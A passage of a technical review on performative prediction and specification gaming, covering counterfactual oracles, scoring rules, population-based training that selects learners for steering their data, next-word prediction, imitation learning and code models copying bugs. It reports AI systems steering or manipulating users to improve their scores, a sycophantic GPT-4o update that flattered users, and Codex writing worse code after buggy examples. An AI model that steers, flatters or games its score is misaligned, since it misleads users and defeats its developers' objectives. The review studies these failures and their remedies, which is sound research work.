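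For models trained on fixed historical data, the reply is stronger than the argument, because the danger depends on a way of choosing forecasts that such training never selected for. If a model generalised that way anyway, it would score well and miss the intended outcome, but training would not have favoured the behaviour for its score. That would be closer to goal misgeneralisation than to specification gaming. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, also lists this route as a case of generalisation.

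### Forecasts that nobody reads

The oldest of the proposed remedies removes the influence itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider a question-answering oracle and assume the worst about its ability to manipulate readers. In their "counterfactual oracle", a random event $E$ occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The rest of the time the oracle gets a reward of zero and is shut down before anyone reads what it wrote. For a quantity $F$ and an answer $o$, the reward is

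$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 otherwise. Since only hidden answers count, and a hidden answer cannot affect $F$, the score is proper again. The best answer is the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) expresses the same point as a diagram with two copies of the world, in which the actual world has no path to the reward.

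Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. When they published a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For a company that would have made 6 without a published forecast, the network learned to forecast 6, and publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5.

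So the method gives up accuracy about the actual world. *Contest*, a post inviting questions for such oracles, warns that the answer may mean nothing real to its readers because it concerns a different world. This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts, and describes a variant in which the answer is hidden only in the model the system plans with, so real users always see it.

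The guarantee also requires a scoring system that is safe from tampering and a question precise enough to score automatically. The oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in a hundred is hidden, it needs a hundred questions for each training example. If users respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle, the first oracle will forecast what happens when they read the second oracle's answer.

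Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the idea would work for a language model that is merely prompted to imagine that its forecast goes unread. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so the model might infer that something strange had happened, such as a hostile AI taking control. Other AI systems might also predict what the unread forecast would say and act on it. The researchers think the prompt would have to describe a world with no powerful AI. Asking only about the past prevents the forecast from directly influencing the outcome, but it limits what people can ask.

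Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers they believe to be safe. This limits manipulation through clever wording but does not stop self-fulfilling forecasts, since naming a share on the list could be enough to make investors buy it. Users can safely combine two such oracles to get a longer answer only if they can check and reward the first one's answer before they ask the second. Otherwise, the combined answer might be harmful even if each part is harmless.

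### Forecasts conditional on the response

Another approach is to forecast the outcome under each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of Covid-19. A forecast of many cases leads the government to impose social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads it to do nothing, and cases rise. No single forecast is right, but a pair of forecasts can be, if one predicts many cases without distancing and the other predicts few cases with it.

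Making a forecast conditional on the readers' response works if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. The chance of the outcome given the response then doesn't depend on the forecast, so a correct forecast always exists. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary if we know only which variables affect which. The condition is hard to establish in practice. Conditional forecasts would also help little with a bank run, because the readers' response is to withdraw their money, and predicting a run given the withdrawals is close to trivial.

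Even where a correct forecast exists, an ordinary scoring rule may not reward it. Suppose a user chooses between two actions, and the first leads to a good result 50% of the time and the second 25%. The user picks whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the user takes the first action, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first action works only 20% of the time, the user takes the second, and the expected squared error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast is never scored because the user doesn't take the first action.

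Boeken and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on how users respond, ordinary scoring rules can reward a false forecast even about the action the user takes. An unusual user might choose the easily predicted action only if the forecast gives a particular wrong number for it. The forecaster would then score better by giving that number, despite the small error.

They offer two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster according to how much the user values the result, plus a small bonus for accuracy. This assumes that the user always takes the action with the highest expected value, that someone can write that value down, and that the actions differ in value by a known minimum. Hubinger and colleagues object that designers who specify which outcomes are desirable and reward the predictor for them are effectively building an agent.

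The other way is to stop rewarding predictability. Boeken and colleagues use repeated outcomes to estimate the squared error that even an accurate forecast would have, then subtract it so that the score measures only the forecaster's inaccuracy. The forecaster of the responsive coin would then have no reason to exaggerate. The estimate needs at least two independent outcomes for every response, which is possible for traffic on a road but not for a single financial crisis. The corrected score also doesn't distinguish between fixed points, so in the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all get a perfect score of zero.

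### Forecasters in competition

Hudson keeps the conditional questions but asks them of two or more forecasters, and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. If all the forecasters are honest, each gets zero whichever action the user takes. No forecaster gains by steering the user towards an action whose outcome is easier to predict, because the others' scores would rise by as much.

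With the same two actions and the logarithmic score, a lone forecaster averages $-0.693$ if the user takes the first action and $-0.562$ if the user takes the second, so it gains 0.131 by understating the first action's chance of success. Suppose instead that there are two forecasters and the user believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If both claim that the first action works 20% of the time, the user takes the second, neither forecaster beats the other, and both get zero. If one switched to the true 50%, the user would take the first action and that forecaster would beat its rival by 0.223 on average. The shared false forecast is therefore not an equilibrium, a state in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecast.

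Hudson proves that in every equilibrium under this rule, the user takes the action they really prefer and all forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be somewhat wrong. He also proves that a scoring rule that treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike must be zero-sum to have this property, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can again have a reason to steer the user's choice, because if it knows more than its rival about one action, it expects to win if the user takes that action. The list of actions must also be detailed enough to cover the choices the forecast could influence. In Hudson's example, if a professor asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecast can still influence what they order there.

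Hudson tested the idea on neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately let the training gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, pass through the forecast's effect on the user's choice. Networks trained without competition learned to steer that choice. Compared with networks trained in competition, they were more accurate about whichever action the user took, but less accurate across all the actions and less useful to the user. Competition prevented the steering even when the competing forecasts came from two slightly different versions of one network.

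In a further experiment, Hudson started with networks that already steered the user's choice. Blocking the gradient through that choice, which he likens to training on historical data, reduced the steering. Competition between two differing forecasts reduced it faster and further. The networks were small and the world was invented, but they learned to steer from a gradient that ordinary training on past data never computes.

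## Training and selection procedures that reward influence

Selecting among models can also produce one that steers its users, even without a special gradient like the one in Hudson's experiment. Developers compare models and keep the ones that score best. If the models have already affected the data used to compare them, this selection can favour a model for its influence.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents small tests to find out when this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in an algorithm's input data caused by its own behaviour. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) calls such shifts endogenous, to distinguish them from drift that would occur without the model.

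Some of these shifts are welcome, such as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted. Others are worrying. For example, a news site's recommender that is scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score either by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard the second as cheating, because it changes the task instead of solving it.

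### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, the incentive is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

Developers routinely hide incentives from the models they train. For example, a classifier would score higher if it memorised the answers to its test set, so developers keep the test set out of training. When some readers are easier to predict than others, the news recommender has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away. A training method hides this incentive if it never connects today's recommendations with tomorrow's readers. Even if the method does connect them, the recommender may not learn to drive readers away, because working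 out which articles do so could be too hard.

A model's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is absent. The incentive may only be hidden, and a seemingly harmless change to the training method could reveal it.

### A test in which steering pays

Krueger and colleagues' supervised test has no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero. The second always has variance 1, while the first has variance $s\sigma^2$, where the state $s$ is either 0 or 1. The learner's own prediction sets the next state:

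$$s_{t+1}=0 \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \hat y_2>0.5.$$

The intended solution is to predict zero for both, which gives an expected loss of $1+\sigma^2$ per step. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for $y_2$ adds about $0.5^2=0.25$ to the current loss, but it makes $y_1$ exactly zero at the next step, which removes $\sigma^2$ from the expected loss there. Doing this at every step gives a loss of about 1.25 per step, so steering lowers the expected loss whenever $\sigma^2$ exceeds 0.25. Predicting zero is then performatively stable but not performatively optimal.

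Plain gradient descent does not exploit the opportunity. It adjusts $\hat y_2$ using only the current error, whose slope averages $2\hat y_2$, so it keeps moving the prediction back towards zero. Adding the next step's loss to the calculation would make no difference here, because the state flips at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, leaving no slope to follow.

### How copying the best learners finds the exploit

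Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The method trains many learners side by side. Every $T$ steps, it ranks them by score, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and makes small random changes to every learner's settings. The copies include the learned parameters, so a prediction above 0.5 can spread directly.

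Suppose $\sigma^2=1$, and compare a learner that predicts zero with one that has drifted to $\hat y_2=0.6$. This drift happens easily because each update moves the prediction towards the latest random value of $y_2$. The first learner has an expected loss of 2, while the second has an expected loss of $1+0.6^2=1.36$ because its previous prediction has already removed the variance of $y_1$. The second learner therefore ranks higher, and population-based training copies it. Gradient descent pulls the copies back towards zero, but the next round of selection again favours learners still above the threshold.

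The learners almost never exploited the shift without population-based training, but large populations often did with it, even though the loss function was the same. Exploitation was more common with larger populations and with shorter intervals between selection steps. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that exploits the shift, and more frequent selection gives that learner more chances to be copied.

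Two control experiments show that the cause is more general than this method. They used a second test, a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's reward and subtracts a full point from the next. An agent that optimizes only the current round's reward should defect, and a basic reinforcement learner set up that way did. Adding population-based training again led many agents to cooperate.

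In one control, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer optimiser that maximised the total reward over the last $T$ rounds. Agents learned to cooperate only when $T$ was greater than 1, which is what one would expect if the outer loop had a longer horizon than the agents inside it.

Population-based training, though, led to cooperation even at $T=1$, when it evaluated agents on a single round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between an agent's actions in successive rounds. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so its current reward already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation.

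The other control isolated this effect using Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. The agent usually repeats its last action, so its records mostly show defection after defection, which earns $-0.5$, and cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. This makes cooperation look better than it is for a single round. When Krueger and colleagues started the agent with an invented memory of a bad defection and a favourable first state, it ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without these starting conditions, it always learned to defect. A learner with no foresight can therefore fail the test, but the result is little evidence of how often one would.

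### A simulated news site

To test whether the same thing could happen in a less artificial task, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network learned, by ordinary supervised training, to predict which article a user would click, and the site put an article drawn from those predictions at the top of the page. Seeing an article at the top raised that type of user's interest in that type of article. The more the top article interested users, the more likely they were to return.

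In the experiment, 20 recommenders ran at a time, with and without a selection step that copied the most accurate ones every ten time steps. Selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests changed more overall. The site typically ended up with a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

The simulation's rules guaranteed some drift, but selection increased it among recommenders with accuracy above about 60%. Below that threshold, recommenders under selection changed their users less than the others did. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. The threshold is hard to interpret, though, because users who have become more alike are also easier to predict, so high accuracy may partly be a result of the drift.

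### Rotating the learners

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each one leaves before it can benefit from its own influence. In the supervised test, a learner that predicts 0.6 still incurs the extra loss of 0.36, but the later reduction in loss goes to the learner that replaces it, so steering lowers a learner's rank instead of raising it.

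Context swapping reduced exploitation in both small tests nearly to the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was small populations with very short intervals, where agents in the prisoner's dilemma still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped the Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation.

On the simulated news site, the method did not noticeably reduce the drift under selection, and without selection it mainly made learning worse. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this task because each copy of the site develops different readers, so a recommender that fits one copy may not fit the next. Real groups of users would differ in the same way.

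### Whether such a system is still supervised

In the supervised test, the learners that steer meet all three criteria for specification gaming: they score well, they miss the intended solution, and the selection procedure copied them because of their score. Context swapping also provides a check by changing the objective and little else. The loss and the update rule stay the same, and the only change is which learner benefits from the lower loss that steering produces. With that change, the steering nearly disappears.

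Each learner is supervised, since it fits its predictions to observed values by gradient descent. The outer loop works by trial and error. It tries many learners, measures the results of their behaviour, and keeps the successful ones regardless of why they succeeded. The gaming comes from this outer loop, which resembles reinforcement learning even though its score is a prediction loss rather than a reward.

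An outer loop is dangerous only when the data respond to the model and the procedure then compares models on those data. If developers run population-based training on a fixed set of labelled photographs, no learner can change the labels, so there is no influence to select for. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the choice of learning algorithm is part of the specification. The score defines the goal, but the algorithm helps determine which ways of reaching it are open to the learner.

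### Choosing models by live results

A company that releases versions of a model, measures how each performs with real users and keeps the better one is running an outer loop by hand. For example, if the hypothetical hospital that rationed radiotherapy tried both ways of rationing and kept the one with the higher AUC after deployment, it would choose the one that led to more deaths.

Companies do make decisions this way. OpenAI (2026) reports in its release notes that it shortened the default thinking time of a ChatGPT model after observing that users preferred faster responses, and that it bases such changes on ongoing experiments.

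The best-documented failure is the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which compare the results of giving different versions to different groups of users. OpenAI reports that the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

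This is good evidence that a live metric can favour behaviour that developers would want to reject. It is weak evidence about purely supervised models, because OpenAI partly blames changes to the reward signals used in training. It also does not show a model winning a trial by changing its users rather than by pleasing them as they already were.

Selection by hand is also much weaker than population-based training, which replaced 4 of the 20 recommenders on the simulated news site every ten steps. A company that compares two or three versions before a release has far fewer chances to select an unusual one. The selection pressure would grow if the company automated the comparison and ran it continuously.

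### Next-word prediction rewards no steering

During training, a language model that learns to predict text cannot make its task easier by steering the text towards passages that are simple to continue. The text is already fixed, and the model predicts each word from the actual words before it, whatever it predicted for them.

Suppose that after some opening, half the texts continue with word A and half with word B. The word after A is always the same, while the word after B is equally likely to be any of eight. A model that correctly gives A and B a 50% chance each has an average loss of $\ln 2=0.69$ on the first word and $\tfrac12\ln 8=1.04$ on the second, for a total of 1.73. A model that gives A a 90% chance and B 10% has an average loss of 1.20 on the first word. Its loss on the second is still 1.04, because half the texts still contain B, so its total is higher, at 2.24.

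If the model were instead scored on text it had generated itself, the same exaggeration would reduce its total loss to 0.53, because the hard case would arise only 10% of the time. The incentive to steer therefore depends on whether the model generated the text, and with fixed text it is absent, not merely hidden.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this property consequence-blindness.

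*How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a prediction should depend only on how likely a word is to appear in the training text, and never on the consequences of predicting it. The post distinguishes this from ignoring the future altogether, which language models do not do.

### How training prepares for later words

A transformer, the usual design for language models, computes a set of internal states at each position in a text, and the computations at later positions can read them. Training therefore adjusts the states at one position partly for the benefit of later predictions. Write $\theta_i$ for the weights as used at position $i$ and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$. The model uses the same weights everywhere, so the total gradient is

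$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\sum_{i}\;\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j=i$ improve the current prediction, and those with $j>i$ make the current computation more useful later.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) measured how much the second kind of term matters by comparing ordinary training with "myopic" training, which deletes those terms. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but each state is trained only for the prediction at its own position.

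Ordinary models did much better than myopic ones on an artificial task. The answer at some positions was a sum of sines of the previous ten inputs, which is hard to compute all at once but easy if the model works out each sine when the input arrives. Ordinary models learned to do this even when the sum was needed at only 1% of positions, so about 90% of the stored sines were never used. When the sum was needed at 30% of positions, the ordinary model's scaled loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

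Real text needed much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on short passages:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier states | 5.33 |

Access to earlier states lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model got 94% of that benefit. Most of the information that helped later predictions was apparently a by-product of computation for the current word. In a further experiment on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between myopic and ordinarily trained models grew with size. However, those models had already gone through ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect harm from switching methods.

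### How far ahead models plan

How far ahead models look depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models and examined their internal states before the first word of an answer. They measured how much information these early states shared with the states that determined each later word. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens (words or parts of words). On a task that involved finding a path through a network of points, it stayed high. For short paths, the early states held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model were working backwards from the goal. Training models to predict several tokens at once made no consistent difference.

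Shared information does not prove that a model uses a plan, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a later word and also to choose earlier words that fit that word. In the paper's simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Of the five Qwen-3 models whose internals the paper examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off that model's internal features for "accountant" made it less likely to choose "an".

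The Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets, although Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme in advance and wrote the line to reach it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from the internal states of several larger models at the line break. But when they replaced those states with ones from a different couplet, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. In ordinary text, internal states were no better than word frequencies alone for predicting a token eight places ahead.

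### Why planning ahead is not seeking influence

A language model can use a guess about a later word to predict the current one. For example, it may predict "an" because "accountant" is likely to follow, which lowers its loss on "an". A model that steered the text to make later words easier to predict would choose "an" even where "a" was more likely, because fewer words can follow "an". Training on fixed text penalises this because it raises the loss on the article, while the next word in the training text stays the same.

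The same applies to the preparation that Wu and colleagues measured. A model may give up a little accuracy on the current word to compute something that helps it predict a later one, but this doesn't change the later word. When the model is writing, building a line towards a rhyme does shape the text. Prediction training can teach a model to do this because poets do it, but the training doesn't favour rhymes that are easy to predict.

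These guarantees concern what training rewards, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cautions that a model could still learn something else. They also weaken when the training text includes language model output. Ordinary training still treats every word of such text as fixed, much as repeated retraining treats a bank's new loan records. But if developers chose between models by their loss on text those models had helped write, a model that made its own writing more predictable would have an advantage. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's influence on its data more directly, because it scores text the model has just written.

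## Imitation: copying a demonstrator's side effects and mistakes

A robot or self-driving car can learn from recordings of what people did, just as a language model learns from text people wrote. Behavioural cloning applies supervised learning to these recordings. Each input is what the demonstrator saw, the label is what the demonstrator did next, and training lowers the model's prediction error. The developer wants a model that does the task well, so prediction error is a proxy for task performance.

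The proxy can fail even if the demonstrator is competent, because a recording also contains side effects of the demonstrator's actions, and a model can predict the actions from those side effects. It can also fail because the model learns to copy the demonstrator's mistakes.

### Braking because the brake light is on

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe two networks that learn to drive from video of a human driver. One network's video shows the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other network's video has the dashboard masked. Both networks predict the driver's actions accurately, but only the one trained without the dashboard drives well. The network that sees the dashboard has learned to brake when the light is on, but when it is driving, the light stays off until it brakes.

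This failure is known as causal confusion, because the model treats an effect of the action as its cause. Testing on held-out recordings does not reveal it, because a human is still braking in them and the light comes on at the right moments. The light stops being a reliable sign of when to brake only when the model drives, because the model's own actions then determine what it sees next.

The most common side effect of this kind is a trace of the demonstrator's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it when a demonstrator's successive actions are similar and the model can infer the previous action from its inputs, for example by comparing two video frames.

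Suppose a driver obeys the traffic lights, braking half the time and accelerating half the time, and switches between the two once every 600 frames of video on average. A model that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 599 frames out of 600. Suppose the model can also read the traffic lights, but misreads them once in 100 frames. If the two cues err independently, the model predicts best by adding their log-odds, as the cow classifier did with background and shape. The previous action contributes $\ln 599=6.4$ and the traffic light contributes $\ln 99=4.6$.

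When the light turns green, the previous action was braking, so the model gives braking an 86% chance. In the recording, this causes an error in only one frame, because the driver accelerates anyway and the previous action is then a good predictor again. But if the model is driving and always takes the more likely action, it brakes, and the same thing happens in every following frame, so the car never moves. The model would accelerate only if the network misread the lights less than once in 600 frames.

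### Better predictions, worse driving

De Haan and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison by other researchers, who trained two networks of the same design to drive in a realistic video game. Both networks received an overhead view of the road, and one also received the car's past positions. Perplexity here measures prediction error on held-out recordings, so lower is better.

| Inputs | Validation perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
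|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Images only | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the driver's actions better but drove worse on all three measures. The collision counts varied widely (6.49 ± 5.72 with the history, 3.38 ± 2.55 without), so the size of that difference is uncertain. A developer who chose between the networks by validation score would still have picked the one that drove worse.

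The history also contained useful information, such as the car's speed, so copying may not explain all of the improvement in prediction. In their own experiments, De Haan and colleagues removed this ambiguity by printing the demonstrator's previous action as a small number on the screen of several Atari games. They trained networks with and without the number on the same demonstrations. In Pong, the network trained with the number had a lower error on held-out demonstrations but earned less reward when it played.

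Wen and colleagues tested whether clones copied past actions. In six simulated robot tasks, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. The clones' actions were easier to predict than the expert's in every task. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was almost 40 times smaller for the clone than for the expert. Clones with more predictable actions earned a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some clones of a running robot never started to move.

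Their remedy changes the training objective by adding a second network, which is trained to recover the previous action from the clone's internal features, and penalising the clone for features that allow this. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the clone loses only information about the previous action that isn't shared with the next one. Combined with a general penalty on passing on unneeded information, this significantly improved performance across the tasks without new demonstrations.

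Changing the objective does not always help, though. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to enter a seven-digit password, which requires remembering how many buttons it has already pressed. They added a loss that trained the network to report this count. The network's count became more accurate on held-out demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to the data. Near-perfect demonstrations contain few of the histories that a robot produces when it makes mistakes, so features that track the count in demonstrations can fail to track it in the robot's own attempts.

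In the same task, having the network predict the next 50 steps at once instead of the next 10 helped. The error in recovering the count still grew when the robot acted for itself, but by a factor of 2.9 instead of 7.2. A longer stretch of future actions is presumably harder to guess from the last action alone.

The clearest evidence of what a clone copies comes from *Aero-VPA*, in which Lee (2026) trained a simulated drone on about 5.5 million frames of an expert's flights. On held-out frames, the median error of its next velocity command was 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 missions in simulated forests. Lee then replaced one input at a time with its value from another moment. Replacing the last command changed the drone's output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01. When Lee withheld the last command, the network copied the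 measured velocity instead.

### What recordings leave open

Statistical analysis of the recordings failed to identify which inputs were side effects that should be deleted when De Haan and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, a simple task in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. The usual method checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. The two inputs that guided the expert carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the irrelevant one, the previous action, carried 0.027. All three looked irrelevant because the past had already determined them.

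Letting the clones act in the environment worked. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, tried different subsets in the environment, and favoured those that earned the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this found the right inputs within tens of attempts. They note that the search can be described as reinforcement learning. Trial and error lets a reinforcement learner discover exploits, but here it removed one that supervised training had favoured.

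Another remedy, DAgger, has the demonstrator label the situations the clone encounters with the correct action. Lee's drone had its first successes after one round of this labeling, completing 21.1% of missions, but a second round lowered the rate to 12.8%. On the expert's frames, the clones still copied their previous command.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, agrees that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the model acts. It attributes failures to data coverage, history length and other training choices rather than to supervised learning itself, and notes that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods it was compared with could not. The evidence therefore supports the claim that a clone with lower prediction error on a demonstrator's recordings can perform worse than one with higher error, but not the broader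 claim that cloning does not work.

### Driving planners and correction modules

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, tested whether a driving planner responds to the road or just extends the car's recent path. They took 3,888 situations from recorded traffic and gave many of them new destinations, such as a left turn where the real driver had gone straight. This produced about 9,100 test cases in which the same second of history could call for different actions. A planner trained by imitation reached its destination in 51.0% of the original cases and 20.6% of the new ones.

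This drop overstates how much the planner was copying. The planner proposed six paths and followed the most likely one regardless of the destination, so it was unlikely to do well. Zhou and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason. They also tested a version that followed the path ending nearest the destination, and it succeeded in 30.8% of the new cases. The new destinations may also be harder to reach.

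Adding reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions and leaving the road, raised completion on the new set from 30.8% to 49.6%. But collisions also rose, from 15.6% to 22.3% of cases, and the car left the road more often, up from 8.9% to 26.8%. Much of the change came from cases where the car had previously got stuck, which fell from 44.7% to 1.3%. A car trained with reinforcement learning alone, for the same number of rounds, completed only 4.1% of cases.

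Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, found a related failure in robots that learn from corrections. A large base model controls the robot, and a human operator takes over when it goes wrong. A small module then learns to add a correction to the base model's action. Write $a_b$ for the base model's action, $a_h$ for the operator's and $\Delta$ for the module's output. The module's target is $a_h-a_b$, so its error is

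$$\Delta-(a_h-a_b)=(a_b+\Delta)-a_h.$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy $f=a_b+\Delta$ that imitates the operator directly. If the module receives $a_b$ as an input, it can produce any such policy by setting $\Delta=f-a_b$, which cancels the base action. Every correction module therefore corresponds to exactly one policy with the same error, so learning the correction is the same problem as learning the operator's whole action. That is too much for a small module to learn from a handful of corrections, and it discards what the base model can do.

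Guo and colleagues therefore withhold the base action and give the module only the size of the movement the base model proposes. In a simulated task of placing a flexible pad, the base model succeeded in 57.5% of trials, and the corrected robot in 95.0%. When they gave the module the base action, success fell to 40.0%, lower than with the base model alone. The gripper often hovered over the target, making small adjustments until time ran out.

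The theorem explains less than this result suggests. It allows the module to be any function, and such a module could largely reconstruct the base action from the camera images and the robot's position. Withholding the base action probably helps because a small network can't reconstruct it, and so can't cancel it. The failure comes from learning from too few examples, not from the loss, since a module that solved the imitation problem perfectly would do exactly what the operator would have done.

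### When causal confusion is specification gaming

Causal confusion always meets the first two parts of the test for specification gaming, because the clone predicts the demonstrator well and does the task badly. Whether training favoured the side effect because it improved the score varies from case to case. In Pong it did, because the networks differed only in the printed number, and the number lowered the held-out error. The driver who switches once in 600 frames is a similar case if the network misreads the lights more than once in 600 frames. A network that read the lights perfectly would predict slightly better by ignoring the previous action.

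In the brake-light story, both networks reach a low error, so the score doesn't show whether a network brakes for pedestrians or for the light. This case is closer to goal misgeneralisation. So is the password robot, whose features were right on the demonstrations but failed on its own attempts.

### Learning the demonstrator's mistakes

A demonstrator's mistakes are part of the labels, so no choice of inputs will remove them. If programmers make a certain mistake 5% of the time in a given context, the model with the lowest cross-entropy assigns that mistake a 5% probability there.

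The errors can become much more likely in a prompt that already contains some. Suppose 20% of programmers are careless and put a bug in half of their functions, while the rest do so in 5% of theirs. Without further information, the chance of a bug in the next function is

$$0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.05=14\%.$$

Now suppose the file already contains three functions, all with bugs. A careless programmer would write three buggy functions in a row one time in 8, and a careful programmer one time in 8,000. The author is therefore almost certainly careless, and the chance of a bug in the next function rises to 50%. If all three functions were correct, it would fall to 6.6%. A model that predicts text well has to make this inference. If it predicted only a 5% chance of a bug after three buggy functions, its average loss on that prediction would be 1.52 instead of 0.69.

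The developers of Codex, an early model for writing code, tested for this effect in 2021. They gave it 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. In one version the example solutions were correct, and in another they contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that stops one step too early. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little.

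*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* argues that Codex's worse performance after buggy examples was not due to a lack of ability, because the same model solved more of the problems after good examples. The paper also considers it unlikely that the bugs confused Codex by making the prompt unfamiliar, since its training data contained plenty of poor code. The paper's conclusion that Codex was misaligned with its users also depends on Codex being able to tell when a user wanted correct code. The paper assumes this on the grounds that a little further training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction, but does not test it.

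### Known bugs and their fixes

Later studies tested whether code models repeat specific mistakes that real programmers made, using bugs that can be fixed by changing a single statement. In an example from *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), a programmer needs an iterator for each of two objects, `p1` and `p2`, but the line for the second iterator still names `p1`. The paper also notes that public code often keeps the buggy version alongside the fix in a project's history.

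In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) selected 16,899 simple bugs from ManySStuBs4J, an existing dataset mined from Java projects. They gave Codex and other models the code leading up to each bug and compared the next line each model generated with the programmer's original bug and the later fix. The models produced the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix. Codex's confidence was about the same for bugs as for fixes. Adding automatically generated comments to the prompt reduced the rate of bugs for most models.

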